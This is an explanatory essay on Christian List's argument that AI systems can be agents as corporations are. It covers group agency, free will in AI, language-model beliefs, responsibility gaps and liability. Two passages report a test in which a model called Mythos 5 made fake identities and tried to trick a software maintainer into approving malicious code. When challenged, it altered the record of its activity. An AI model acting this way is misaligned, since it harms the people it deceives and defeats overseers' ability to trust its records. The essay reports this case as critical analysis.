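# Christian List's "Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence": the argument that AI systems can be agents as corporations are

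## Group agents and the question List asks about AI

Group agency is the capacity of an organized collective, such as a company, a court or a state, to pursue goals as an agent distinct from its members. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether any collectives really have this capacity or people only talk as if they do. Christian List, a philosopher at LMU Munich and the London School of Economics, thinks some do, and he and the philosopher Philip Pettit defended that view in their 2011 book, *Group Agency*. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) applied the theory to AI. Driverless cars, drones, trading systems and medical robots increasingly make high-stakes decisions with little human involvement. List asks whether people are always responsible for what such systems do or the systems could bear responsibility themselves, and whether they could reason about right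 and wrong or have rights. He thinks philosophers and lawyers have already had to work through these questions for corporations, and that their answers can serve as a model for AI. He calls the paper exploratory and defends its main claims tentatively.

List had a working paper with the same title at the London School of Economics in 2018, and he deposited a preprint in a philosophy of science archive on 16 May 2019. The abstract of that preprint, *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2019), already contains all the main claims in nearly their final words. *Philosophy & Technology* published the finished version online on 4 August 2021.

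List acknowledges that others compared AI systems with corporations and other group agents before him. The legal scholar Lawrence Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee or claim constitutional rights, and noted that corporations are already allowed to be trustees. Migle Laukyte (2014), in *Artificial agents*, drew on List and Pettit to think about artificial agents in terms of their capacities. Laukyte's *Artificial agents among us* (2017) went further, arguing that artificial agents that meet the conditions on which societies give rights to groups should get similar rights. List also points to his own book with Pettit, which uses a robot as its motivating example of an agent. Laukyte instead takes that robot as a sign that List and Pettit seem to reject the parallel, because they contrast its "bare-bones" agency with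 the full agency of groups.

### What makes something an agent

The comparison depends on a definition of agency that does not favour human beings. For List, an intentional agent is an entity in some environment that meets three conditions. It has beliefs, which are internal states that represent the world around it. It has desires or goals, which are motivational states that represent how it would like the world to be. And it can act on its environment to pursue its goals in line with its beliefs. ("Intentional" is a technical term for states that are about something, as beliefs and desires are. An intentional agent need not plan anything in the everyday sense.) List's example is going to the kitchen because he wants to drink tea and believes that there is tea there. The belief and the desire explain the trip and show why it was sensible.

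These conditions are easy to meet. In a chapter on corporate blame, *Group Responsibility* (2019), List accepts that one can interpret even a thermostat as meeting them: it registers the actual temperature, has a target temperature, and runs the heating to reach the target. But the states have to work together. Laukyte imagines a thermostat that registers 15°C, has a target of 25°C, and responds by setting the temperature to 10°C. It has both kinds of state, but its behaviour makes no rational sense given them, so it fails as an agent. Sophistication varies widely above the level of the thermostat. Human adults, near the top, have emotions, hopes and fears, and can judge their own choices right or wrong. List calls an intentional agent a moral agent if it can make such judgements and respond to them. Many intentional agents, including many animals, are not moral agents.

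The three conditions fit functionalism, the view that a mental capacity is defined by what it does, so different materials can realize it. None of the conditions mentions a brain. On this view, a belief that there is tea in the kitchen is a state that responds to evidence about the kitchen and leads a thirsty person to go there. Neurons can play this role, and perhaps circuits or an arrangement of people could too. If a company's planning office adopts a sales forecast and its factories then order steel to match, the forecast plays the role in the company that a belief plays in a person. David Strohmaier (2020) counts functionalism as one of the two theories that dominate the current debate on group agency.

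List deliberately chose general conditions. He thinks that defining group agency by how individuals must act together to produce it would have been ad hoc, and it would also have left open what people, groups and robots have in common. But a group might satisfy the general conditions only on a generous reading, as the thermostat does, so he needs a separate reason to think that groups really have beliefs and goals.

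### The case for real group agents

There is an easy way to avoid believing in group agents. When someone says that Microsoft intends to increase its profits, perhaps this is shorthand for saying that its managers, board members or shareholders intend it. The philosopher Anthony Quinton took this line in 1975. To say that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law, Quinton wrote, is only to say that all or most industrial workers are. List answers with an argument that has two premises:

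1. Treating certain organized collectives as intentional agents is indispensable for explaining their behaviour.
2. Whenever a property is indispensable in this way to explaining what an entity does, there is provisional reason to believe that the entity has it.

It follows that there is provisional reason to believe that those collectives really are intentional agents.

List draws support for the first premise from social science. Economists model a firm as an agent that maximizes its expected profits given its beliefs about its market. "Realist" theorists of international relations model states in the same way, and game theorists modelled the Cold War as a contest between two rational players, the United States and the Soviet Union. List remarks that a profit-maximizing firm may fit the economist's picture of a self-interested rational agent better than any human being does. The second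 premise is a principle from the philosophy of science that we should find out what exists by consulting the best available theories and seeing which entities are indispensable to them. Physicists cannot explain certain phenomena without gravity and electromagnetic fields, which is a reason to think both are real. List argues that the same standard should apply to groups. He keeps the word "provisional" because scientists revise their theories, and because there may be special reasons to distrust a particular one.

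Many collectives fail the test. The pedestrians on a street are not an agent, because ascribing goals to the whole crowd would not help explain anything. List concedes that Quinton may well have been right about the working class, because it is too amorphous. Less obviously, striking workers and villagers who work together to provide a public good also fail, even though they cooperate and may share intentions. Their actions have a joint effect, but each person's own beliefs and goals explain what that person does, so there is no need to posit a further agent. A firm or state whose members fight over its direction for years can still be a group agent, as long as observers cannot explain its overall behaviour without treating it as one.

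### A verdict that no judge holds

A group can also hold a view that none of its members holds. The standard example, which List takes from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, is a court of three judges in a breach-of-contract case. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if the defendant did the action in question, the contract prohibited it, and the contract was valid. Each judge thinks that two of these conditions are met and one is not, but they disagree about which one, so each condition is rejected by a different judge.

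| Question | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the defendant do it? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Did the contract prohibit it? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Was the contract valid? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the defendant liable? | No | No | No | No |

Each judge holds consistent views and thinks the defendant is not liable, but each of the three premises passes by two votes to one. If the court votes on the premises and derives its verdict from them (the premise-based procedure), it must find the defendant liable, against the unanimous opinion of its members.

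The court could vote on liability alone and find for the defendant, but to stay consistent it would then have to reject at least one premise that a majority of the judges accepts. The majority views in the table are inconsistent, so any consistent set of views must depart from the majority on at least one issue. More generally, List points out that no democratically organized group can guarantee consistent judgements on logically connected issues if it always follows the majority on every issue.

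The group's view still depends on its members' views, in a way called supervenience. One set of facts supervenes on another if the first cannot differ unless the second does. Here, the nine answers that the judges give to the three questions, together with the procedure they follow, determine the verdict. But the judges' views on one issue do not always settle the court's view on that issue. Suppose that all three judges in a second court think the defendant never did the action, and that they accept the other two premises. They all vote "no" on liability, as the judges in the first court did, but the premise-based procedure now yields "not liable", the opposite of the first court's verdict. The verdicts differ because the two sets of judges disagree about the other questions, which is why List describes the dependence as "holistic".

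This refutes the simplest version of Quinton's shorthand. "The court holds the defendant liable" cannot mean that all or most of the judges hold the defendant liable, because none of them does. List and Pettit infer from such cases that facts about group agents do not readily reduce to facts about individuals, and that one cannot predict the former from the latter. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that this inference is invalid. The court example gives that criticism some support, since anyone who knows the nine answers and the procedure can work out the verdict in a few seconds. The example shows that a group's opinion may differ from every member's opinion on the same question, but not that a complete description of the members and their rules would leave something out. The case for realism about group agents therefore has to rest mostly on the indispensability argument.

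### The sceptics

The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez holds that individual members are always causally responsible for what an organization does, and that anyone who ascribes intentions to a corporation is ascribing "as-if" intentions. List can accept most of the causal claim. He agrees that a group cannot act unless some of its members act. A person cannot act without a visual cortex and muscles either, he notes, and yet it is the person who acts. (The comparison is imperfect, as he admits, because muscles are not agents and members are.)

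The "as-if" claim is the more serious one, and List anticipates it. A critic might accept that economists do well to treat firms as agents but deny that firms are agents. List replies with his two-premise argument. When scientists cannot explain something without ascribing a property, they ordinarily take that as evidence that the property is real, and the critic needs a reason to make an exception for groups. A functionalist can add that if a company's forecast responds to evidence and guides action as a belief does, a critic who calls it a mere as-if belief should be able to name what is missing. The obvious candidate is conscious experience. List agrees that groups have none, but his three conditions do not require it.

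Irina Spiegel's *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (16 June 2026) criticizes the 2011 book. Spiegel argues that List and Pettit take everyday sentences such as "Russia is the aggressor" literally, then use logic to support an intuition already present in the language. Spiegel prefers the work of the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who explains human group behaviour by an evolved ability of individuals to coordinate on common goals, first with partners and later across whole cultures, without adding any further agents. Spiegel grants that talk of group agents may be simpler, but points out that the laws of thermodynamics are also far simpler than the particle statistics to which they reduce. Spiegel also denies that the voting paradoxes reveal a group mind, since one could equally say that the judges had failed to form a collective view, or relax the conditions on the vote until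 they could form one.

The complaint about everyday language is partly fair, since List does appeal to ordinary speech alongside social science. But his first premise doesn't need that appeal, because it rests on the explanations that economists and political scientists give. Those would be no worse if nobody else ever spoke of what Russia wants. The comparison with thermodynamics is also awkward for a sceptic, because few physicists conclude that temperature is a figure of speech, even though it reduces to the motion of particles. List can likewise say that group agents are real even though they depend entirely on what individuals do.

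Spiegel's objection to the word "indispensable" is stronger. Spiegel takes Tomasello's work to suggest that explanations in terms of individuals are possible in principle, and that AI-assisted research may supply more of them. If "indispensable" means that no such explanation could exist, List's first premise is doubtful, because the court of three judges plainly does not meet that standard and perhaps no firm or state does. If it means that social scientists would lose explanations they now rely on, the premise is much more plausible, though future research could overturn it. This weaker reading better fits List's description of the premise as partly empirical and its conclusion as provisional. Even on this reading, List concedes that the rational-actor models of firms and states are "somewhat simplistic", and someone who already regards the profit-maximizing firm as a convenient fiction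 will want better evidence than economists' continued use of it.

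## Why List thinks AI systems can be agents in their own right

List thinks his three conditions for agency can be met by at least three kinds of "hardware": biological in people and other animals, electronic in robots and computer systems, and social in companies, courts and states. He expects the boundaries between them to blur as engineers build biological robots and organizations rely more on technology.

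*Beyond Personhood* (Dai 2024) uses List and Pettit's definition to show how a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, might count as an agent. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, encode information about the world in general, and the activations it computes while processing a text encode information about the current conversation. The model's goals come from the user's prompt and the developer's fine-tuning, and it acts by producing text. A similar model that controls a robot arm can also move a bowl to the sink. Dai calls this conception of agency "mechanistic" and contrasts it with a "volitional" one, drawn from the philosopher Charles Taylor, in which an agent actively makes decisions in accordance with its internal desires. Dai thinks AI does not qualify as an agent in the volitional sense.

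List also proposes that group agents are a special case of AI. He borrows the term "social software" from Rohit Parikh, who coined it for the idea that some social phenomena are computational processes running in a social system. Parikh had in mind procedures, institutions and voting systems generally, not group agents in particular, but the idea extends easily to them. The three judges in the contract case are in effect running a short program, and a spreadsheet could run the same one. Firms and AI systems both combine information from many sources, need some consistency in their overall views, and must revise them when new information arrives. List mentions these similarities only as topics for further study.

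If List is right about this, people were living with artificial agents long before there were computers. But calling a company an AI system is no evidence that a driverless car is an agent. A company's members have beliefs and goals of their own, unlike the components of a car's computer. A functionalist thinks this difference doesn't matter as long as states of the whole system play the right roles, so someone has to show that they do in electronic systems too.

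### Interpretation as evidence

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with the more tractable question of whether a digital computer could do well in an "imitation game". To do well, the computer would have to answer written messages so that an observer took it for a human being. List points out that the game has other versions, such as one that could test whether a self-driving car can pass for a human-driven one in complicated traffic.

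Daniel Dennett's test is whether taking the "intentional stance" towards something, which means treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals, helps to explain and predict what it does. This helps with people and complex animals, and List thinks it helps with firms. Physics works better for a volcano or the solar system. List expects the two tests to agree most of the time, since anything that observers can successfully interpret as an agent should do well in a suitable imitation game, and vice versa.

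For Dennett, at least in the core form of his view, being an agent just is being predictable in this way, whereas List treats predictability as evidence that the three conditions hold. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) compares predictability to a driving licence, which is good evidence that its holder can drive but is not the same thing as being able to drive. So on List's view a system might mislead everyone who interprets it, or have beliefs and goals that nobody has detected.

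The imitation game looks like the weaker evidence of agency in today's chatbots. Developers train language models on huge amounts of human writing, so one would expect the models to imitate human conversation well whether or not they have stable beliefs. It is harder to see how imitation alone would make a system's choices predictable across many new situations.

### Choice and control in a deterministic machine

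The 2025 paper sets out criteria for free will in AI, without claiming that any current system meets them. List has in mind the ordinary notion that a judge uses to distinguish a premeditated crime from harm done by a sleepwalker. It does not require a power to override the laws of nature. An entity has free will in this sense if it meets three conditions:

1. **Intentional agency:** it acts in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
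2. **Alternative possibilities:** there are different courses of action that it could take.
3. **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and intentions are the "difference-making causes" of what it does.

List argues that anything that meets the first condition also meets the second, because anyone who explains an action as a choice has to assume that there were alternatives. Political scientists who explain a vote assume that the voter could have picked another party. Investigators who want to know why a self-driving car failed to stop at a junction likewise assume that it could have stopped.

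When List votes "yes" in a committee by raising his arm, his intention has causal control over the action if he would not have raised his arm without the intention, and would have raised it with the same intention in other similar circumstances. A precise pattern of firing neurons is too specific to be the difference-maker, because a slightly different pattern would also have raised his arm. For an AI system, the question is whether citing its representations and goals as causes sometimes explains its actions better than citing details of its algorithm.

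An obvious objection is that the algorithms are deterministic, so the system never has a real alternative. Almost 60% of the philosophers in a recent survey think that free will is compatible with determinism, but some of them get there by dropping the requirement of alternative possibilities, and List keeps it. He appeals instead to levels of description. Suppose that the complete physical state *s* of a car's computer fixes its next state, *T(s)*. An explanation in terms of beliefs and goals ignores most of the detail in *s* and mentions only a coarser state *m(s)*, such as "detects a gap in the traffic and aims to turn left". Two physical states can share that description and still lead to different outcomes:

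*m(s₁) = m(s₂)*, but *m(T(s₁)) ≠ m(T(s₂))*.

The car pulls out in one case and waits in the other, and both are possible given only the coarse state. List argues that this is the kind of possibility that matters for free will, since choosing is something agents do, and agents appear at the coarse level.

But things that aren't agents can have this sort of openness too. Under a coarse description, a tossed coin could land either way, yet it chooses nothing. List says that the point about levels holds for systems in general. So the difference between the car and the coin has to be that the best explanation of the car treats it as a choosing agent, and a lot depends on what makes an explanation the best one.

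### The chess computer problem

One can describe a chess program as choosing, since it considers the legal moves and picks the one that its objective function ranks highest. List notes that one can also describe it as a function that maps each position on the board to the next, with no mention of options or goals. A thermostat likewise has a good mechanical explanation. List concludes that people should ascribe free will to a system only if treating it as a choice-making agent is clearly the better explanation. For human beings it often is, and he would say the same of an AI system so complex that non-intentional explanations become "practically infeasible".

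Whether an explanation is feasible depends on who attempts it, since researchers with better tools may manage one that is beyond everyone else. If a system stopped being an agent when they succeeded, agency would depend on what observers can compute, which is incompatible with List's realism. But List distinguishes the evidence for agency from its definition, so he can reply that feasibility affects only the strength of the evidence. People would still be agents even if a future neuroscientist could calculate every movement of a human body from its cells.

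The reply works for complex systems but makes it hard to rule out simple ones. If a simple mechanical explanation only removes one reason to believe in an agent, the chess program may still be an agent. It represents the board, ranks the outcomes and moves accordingly, which seems to satisfy the definition. List says that calling it a choice-making agent would credit it with richer capacities than it plausibly has, but the definition does not require rich capacities. He also concedes in a footnote that the mechanical description may not eliminate choice if the function can only be specified by referring back to the program's objective.

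List could instead rely on causal control, which does not depend on observers. If a programmer changes the chess program's objective function, its moves change systematically, whatever anyone can calculate. This would preserve his realism, but it would also include the chess program again. Since he already allows that free will may come in degrees, accepting the program as a very minimal case seems less of a problem than making agency depend on the state of human science.

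### Do language models have stable beliefs?

A critic may doubt that language models meet even the first condition, since they can give inconsistent answers to different users or differently worded prompts, and have famously been called "stochastic parrots" that produce statistically likely text. List answers with an argument by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann (2025). Training rewards a model for predicting text, and tracking what is true may be a good way to do that, just as accurate beliefs about the route help a person get from Prague to Toronto. Some internal states could therefore come to work as beliefs, although nobody designed them to. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that whether this happens is largely an empirical question.

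Researchers have since gathered some evidence on whether language models have beliefs. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed conditions for counting an internal state as belief-like, and *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) applies them to several models. In large models, internal states tracked the truth of statements well, and altering those states reliably changed the models' behavior. The second result matters for List because a belief has to guide action as well as carry information. However, the states were only moderately coherent with one another.

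Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran something close to Dennett's test. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting social science experiments. For each case they made 16 different requests, some for a probability and others for a decision. They then checked whether a single number, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. For the most capable models, the predictions put answers in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Those models also tended to respond differently when the same decision was framed as a bet, an effect that was largely absent in the strongest model.

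This is good evidence against the blanket claim that language models have nothing like stable beliefs. Smolin and Wilder note that a sceptic could accept every prediction and still deny that the models really believe anything, and List's distinction allows this. The experiment also reveals less about goals, because 12 of the 16 requests specified the threshold, costs or payoffs to use. Stability over time is a separate question. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes how strongly a model holds a belief from how stable the belief is. It finds little exact coherence but does link stability to more resilient behaviour.

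It is also unclear which entity would hold the beliefs. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in the models' stated probabilities depended on which line of reasoning they happened to follow. So two running copies of one model can disagree. List says that free will would belong to the whole choice-making system and not to the computer that runs it, but this does not settle whether that system is the model or one conversation with it. The problem is rarely as acute for companies, because a company usually has one board and one set of accounts.

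Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words have literal meaning only if the model has certain kinds of intentions, which it cannot plausibly have. Even if they are right, AI systems could still be agents by List's definition, since a drone can have a target and a map of the coast without meaning anything by the signals it sends.

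### Initiative and life

Many AI systems do nothing until someone gives them a task. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that they therefore do not act on their own, and that their agency is part of a collaboration in which humans "initiate, supervise, and manage" what the machines do. List replies that a system can be a choice-making agent when it is active, even if it is dormant the rest of the time, like a hibernating animal. He also imagines a military drone that patrols a coastline for long periods and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance.

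*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave a goal to Mythos 5, an unreleased model from the AI company Anthropic. The model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities, and tried to trick one maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered the record of its earlier activity to make that activity look harmless. Humans initiated this, but it is hard to say that they were managing it. Being given a goal also doesn't rule out agency, since most employees work on tasks that someone else gave them and people still regard them as agents.

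In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) raise a more basic objection. They belong to a tradition that understands the mind through the activity of living bodies, and they require three things of an agent. It must produce or at least sustain itself as something distinct from its surroundings. Its norms must arise from what it needs to continue. And it must itself be the source of its interaction with the environment, regulating it by those norms. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three requirements. Its metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from the water. Sugar is good for it and poison bad because sugar sustains this process and poison disrupts it, and the bacterium moves accordingly. A language model depends on people to keep it running, and its developers choose the measure of error used to train it. Barandiaran and Almendros think it partly meets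 the third requirement when engineers give it memory and tools, but fails the other two.

They grant that language models easily count as agents on a functionalist view of the mind, so the dispute is mostly about which definition to use. List's definition fits how economists and engineers explain behaviour, while theirs captures the fact that things can go well or badly for a bacterium. Their definition could still weaken List's comparison between AI systems and corporations. A company replaces staff who leave, has to earn enough to avoid bankruptcy, and adjusts how it deals with the world to survive. It arguably comes closer to sustaining itself than a language model does, so someone could accept their definition and count some companies, but not language models, as agents.

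### Whose actions are they?

List argues that if an AI system has beliefs and goals, its actions can be its own even though people built it and gave it those goals. He compares the designers to parents, who do much to shape their children. An adult child is still a separate agent, and parents are not normally responsible for what that adult does. The analogy is loose, since parents do not write a specification for their child or retrain the adult when they dislike the results. List adds that evolutionary computing, in which programs evolve in an artificial environment, might produce systems with no human designer.

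List also argues that AI systems are in one way more separate from people than companies are. Humans constitute a group agent, and its attitudes supervene on theirs, whereas they typically only cause an AI system to exist and influence what it does. The same engineers, with the same opinions, could have produced a system that behaves differently because it learned from different data. List has no theorem about AI to match the results on group voting, but he thinks he does not need one, because those results address the worry that a group reduces to the people on whom it supervenes, and an AI system does not supervene on anyone's attitudes. This makes the system distinct from its makers but does not show that it is an agent, since a volcano does not supervene on anyone's attitudes either.

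Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, starts from the same difference but draws the opposite conclusion. Courtenage accepts that machines can be intentional agents but denies that they have the control that moral responsibility requires. If someone secretly implanted beliefs and desires in another person so that the victim willingly did what the manipulator wanted, most people would not hold the victim responsible, even though the victim acted on those desires and felt free. Courtenage thinks design does the same to a machine, because designers need assurance that it will pursue their goal and so must determine what it wants and how it chooses. Letting the machine change its own code would not give it that control, because it would judge each change by standards that came from the original design.

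Founders design companies, so the argument could count against companies too. Courtenage exempts them because they consist of people whose wills the founders did not design. For example, a board can rewrite a company's policies because its members have come to care about the environment. A machine's users and developers, by contrast, are not parts of it. As List notes, Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä went further in 2019 and argued against the moral responsibility of both robots and collective agents.

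Courtenage also complains that a functional approach like List's relies only on observable behaviour and so would miss hidden manipulation. This is not quite fair to List, who treats behaviour only as evidence. But none of his three conditions for free will concerns where an agent's desires came from, and a victim of manipulation can meet all of them. The implanted desire does make the difference to what the victim does. List must either accept that the victim has free will or add a condition about the agent's history. He has a reason to resist adding one, because he thinks no human being would have free will if it required control over everything that shaped a person's character and beliefs.

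Courtenage accepts that upbringing and education shape people without making them unfree, and suggests that a sufficiently "weak" design might leave a machine free enough to be responsible. The example is a robot that is told only to make people happy by being happy itself, and has to learn how. Courtenage does not say how weak the design must be. This matters more for systems like Mythos 5 than for a program that sorts faces into fixed categories, because nobody specified in detail how Mythos 5 should reach its goal. But in Courtenage's account, a manipulated person is still manipulated even if they can choose how to serve the manipulator's purpose. The design would therefore have to leave the system some freedom over its goals as well as how it reaches them.

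## Who answers for what an AI system does

If an AI system's actions are its own and not its builders', it is harder to say who is to blame for the harm those actions cause. List thinks the same problem has already arisen in law with companies. In 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found that the operating company, Townsend Thoresen, had very bad safety standards. But no individual turned out to be legally responsible to an extent that seemed to match the disaster. List, who takes the example from Pettit, remarks that the sinking was in effect treated like a natural disaster, because the law did not recognize the company itself as a possible bearer of responsibility.

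Philosophers call such a case a responsibility gap. List adapts a definition from Johannes Himmelreich, on which a gap exists whenever three things are true:

1. A "merely minimal agent", which can act but does not count as a bearer of responsibility, does X.
2. Nobody else is fully responsible for X.
3. If a normal human person had done X, that person would have been responsible for it.

The first clause excludes storms and earthquakes, which do not act. Himmelreich's version of the second clause is that no one is responsible for X. List adds "fully", which allows for partial gaps, where several managers each deserve some blame but the total still seems too small.

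### Why the shares may not add up

List agrees that people often bear some responsibility for what a company or an AI system does, and he thinks they do so through three kinds of role. For AI, an operator who knowingly and willingly uses the system has an enacting role. Owners, providers and regulators have an authorizing role, and manufacturers and software designers have a design role. But the system may still cause harm when all these people do their jobs properly and none of them is negligent. Suppose a regulator approves a diagnostic system after thorough tests, a doctor uses it as instructed, and it misses a tumour that a human doctor would have been negligent to miss.

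List expects some harms like this because complex, autonomous systems are bound to be somewhat unpredictable. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that manufacturers cannot be responsible for behaviour they cannot predict even in principle. List denies that unpredictability alone is enough to excuse them. This seems reasonable, since releasing an unpredictable machine may itself be reckless.

The way people in companies make decisions together can also produce a shortfall in responsibility. If a board of nine approves a reckless plan by seven votes to two, no member could have changed the result by voting differently. A rule that blames people only for the difference they make would therefore excuse all seven supporters. List mentions a subtler rule, which blames anyone whose vote was a necessary part of some set of votes large enough to pass the plan. Any five of the seven votes would have been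 just enough, so this rule blames all seven. But no rule that blames only a decision's supporters can remove the shortfall in the contract case, because the three judges' procedure can produce a verdict that none of them supports.

### What it takes to be responsible

List argues that a company or machine is not responsible merely because otherwise nobody would be. If a hurricane causes huge damage and few people are to blame, the hurricane does not become responsible. He also imagines a freak stampede in a town centre, in which the pedestrians, the police and the local government all behaved reasonably, and there may be no responsibility to assign. Someone troubled by gaps in responsibility could also deny that they exist, or blame individuals by stricter standards. To count companies or machines as responsible agents, one has to show that they have the right capacities.

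List proposes three conditions for what Pettit calls fitness to be held responsible, and he assumes that they are necessary and jointly sufficient:

- **Moral agency:** the entity can judge its choices right or wrong and respond appropriately to those judgements.
- **Knowledge:** it has the information it needs to make such judgements, or reasonable access to it.
- **Control:** it has the control required to choose between its options.

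A dog fails the first condition, a brainwashed person may fail the second, and someone acting under compulsion fails the third. Free will in List's sense covers control but not moral judgement, so he regards it as necessary but not sufficient for responsibility.

He thinks well-organized companies can meet the first condition through procedures such as compliance departments and ethics committees. They are then "conversable", Pettit's term for being open to challenge by reasons and able to answer with them. Unlike a flood, a mining company can respond when villagers tell it that its dam endangers them. It can dispute the facts, defend the dam, or drain it because the villagers' argument is good.

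A referee of List's paper suggested that companies may be conversable only because their members are. List replies that the company as a whole must be conversable, however that comes about. He concedes that an AI system would need a different mechanism, since it has no human members. In 2021 he did not claim that any truly conversable AI system existed. Today's language models answer moral challenges fluently, but an agent's reasons also have to guide what it does. When someone challenged Mythos 5 during the cybersecurity test described earlier, it altered the record of its activity, which is close to the opposite of what Pettit means by conversability.

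### A licence for high-stakes systems

List proposes that regulators should permit autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are themselves fit to be held responsible or their legal representatives take on full responsibility. Society would decide which settings count as high-stakes, and could require assets or insurance to cover fines and compensation. He proposes a similar rule for powerful organizations, and accepts that if the ferry company Townsend Thoresen really was unfit to be held responsible, it should never have been permitted to run a ferry.

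Where it is unrealistic to build a responsible system, List suggests strict liability like that in the food industry. The owner or operator would have to pay for any harm the system does, even if nobody can show fault. He expects this to encourage safer systems and to stop firms escaping liability by saying "the algorithm did it".

Engineers could try to make an AI system a moral agent in two ways. They could program moral constraints into it, which makes it easier to verify in advance that it will comply. But moral philosophers have found it extremely difficult to codify morality, and no list of instructions could cover every situation in which a self-driving car might have to choose between hitting a child and damaging a parked vehicle. Engineers could instead train the car on thousands of traffic situations, each paired with the morally desirable response. This may reproduce human judgement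 better, but its reliability is harder to check in advance. List concludes that there may be a trade-off between verifiability and moral adequacy.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, combines elements of both approaches. It mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but sets firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Because Claude learns these rules through training too, they are probably harder to verify than constraints written directly into a program.

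### Too strict on machines, too harsh on people?

Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, attacks both halves of List's rule. Da Silva argues that requiring machines to be moral could keep valuable ones off the market. Even the best healthcare systems injure and misdiagnose patients, and a diagnostic program might do better even if it had no grasp of morality. Regulators could monitor its performance and withdraw it if it became dangerous. But List would also allow the program if someone accepted liability for it. The objection would be decisive if he instead required every high-stakes system to be a moral agent.

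Da Silva thinks this alternative is unfair. A gap arises only when nobody is fully responsible, so a law that makes someone fully liable imposes a burden that person does not deserve. The burden could also be far heavier than in existing cases of strict liability, since a mistaken military strike can do more damage than a bad batch of food. It is also unclear who should be liable when, for example, a medical system keeps learning after its sale and changes in ways that neither its programmers nor the hospital can follow. List quotes a similar worry from Robert Sparrow, who argued in 2007 that it would be unfair to hold an officer entirely responsible for an autonomous weapon that the officer could not control.

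List does not appear to have published a reply, but his paper suggests some. Strict liability requires no finding of fault, so a firm can owe compensation without deserving blame. Under a licensing scheme, the firm also chooses to accept liability in return for permission to operate. Da Silva anticipates this answer and objects that it only extends ordinary corporate liability to a new product. List could accept that as a practical matter, but strict liability also works for contaminated food, which has no beliefs or goals, so the claim that AI systems are agents does not support this half of his rule.

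A footnote in List's paper describes another option, suggested by a referee. In the law of negligence, courts judge conduct by an objective standard of reasonableness. If an AI system behaves unreasonably while advancing its owner's purposes, the law could hold the owner vicariously liable, much as an employer can be liable for an employee. The system would not have to be a moral agent. List only acknowledges the idea, but it answers part of Da Silva's complaint, because a hospital would not have to pay every time its system made an error that a competent doctor could also have made. Vicarious liability also uses the comparison between AI systems and other agents, since courts would judge whether the system acted as a reasonable agent would.

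Da Silva prefers no-fault insurance, at least in medicine. A fund would compensate injured patients without making anyone liable. List's rule already allows for insurance, so the disagreement is partly about who pays. If manufacturers pay premiums that rise with the harm their products do, the scheme resembles strict liability. If the public pays, patients receive the same money, but manufacturers have less reason to prevent injuries, so prevention depends more on the regulator. That may be acceptable in a field as closely regulated as medicine, and Da Silva is right that a single good exception shows the rule should not cover every high-stakes setting.

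### Does the corporate case help?

In *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?* (2019), written before List's final paper appeared, Bhargava and Velasquez criticize earlier writers, including Solum, who also compared AI systems to corporations. They argue that we can learn little about AI from corporate responsibility because corporations consist of people and act through people, while AI systems do neither. A racist organization will change if all its members abandon racism, but a mortgage system with racist rules will carry on as before even if the programmer who wrote them abandons racism.

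This difference matters most for punishment. A fine on a company hurts its shareholders, who then have a reason to control its managers. A machine has no shareholders. Bhargava and Velasquez, who also think such fines are unjust to innocent shareholders, ask whether punishing a self-driving car would mean giving it a virus. List prefers to sanction companies with fines and restrictions on operating permits, but if these were applied to a self-driving car, they would in practice penalize its owner.

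Bhargava and Velasquez also argue that the comparison with corporations makes the case for AI responsibility weaker than it needs to be. They think a company nearly always has an excuse, because it can only do what its members make it do, like a person whose brain an evil neuroscientist controls. An autonomous machine does not depend on its makers in this way once it is running. Courtenage, by contrast, thinks that design itself amounts to manipulation. Bhargava and Velasquez leave open whether AI systems could be responsible and recommend arguing for that responsibility directly.

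List can largely follow this advice, because his three conditions apply to any entity and he treats whether a particular AI system meets them as an empirical question. He uses companies mainly to show that something other than a human being can meet the conditions, so he does not have to show that machines resemble companies in every respect. But if companies can respond to moral reasons only because their members can, they provide little evidence that a machine without members could do the same. In that case, the comparison is more useful as a guide to regulation than as a reason to expect machines to be morally responsible.

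### Gaps in responsibility and gaps in control

Bhargava and Velasquez also call the idea of a shortfall in responsibility confused, because a bad event does not create a fixed amount of blame that someone must receive. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents: responsibility & control gaps*, develop this into an argument that responsibility gaps cannot exist. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, but no human can be blamed. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and that nobody can have a reason to do the impossible. Blame therefore cannot be both fitting and impossible.

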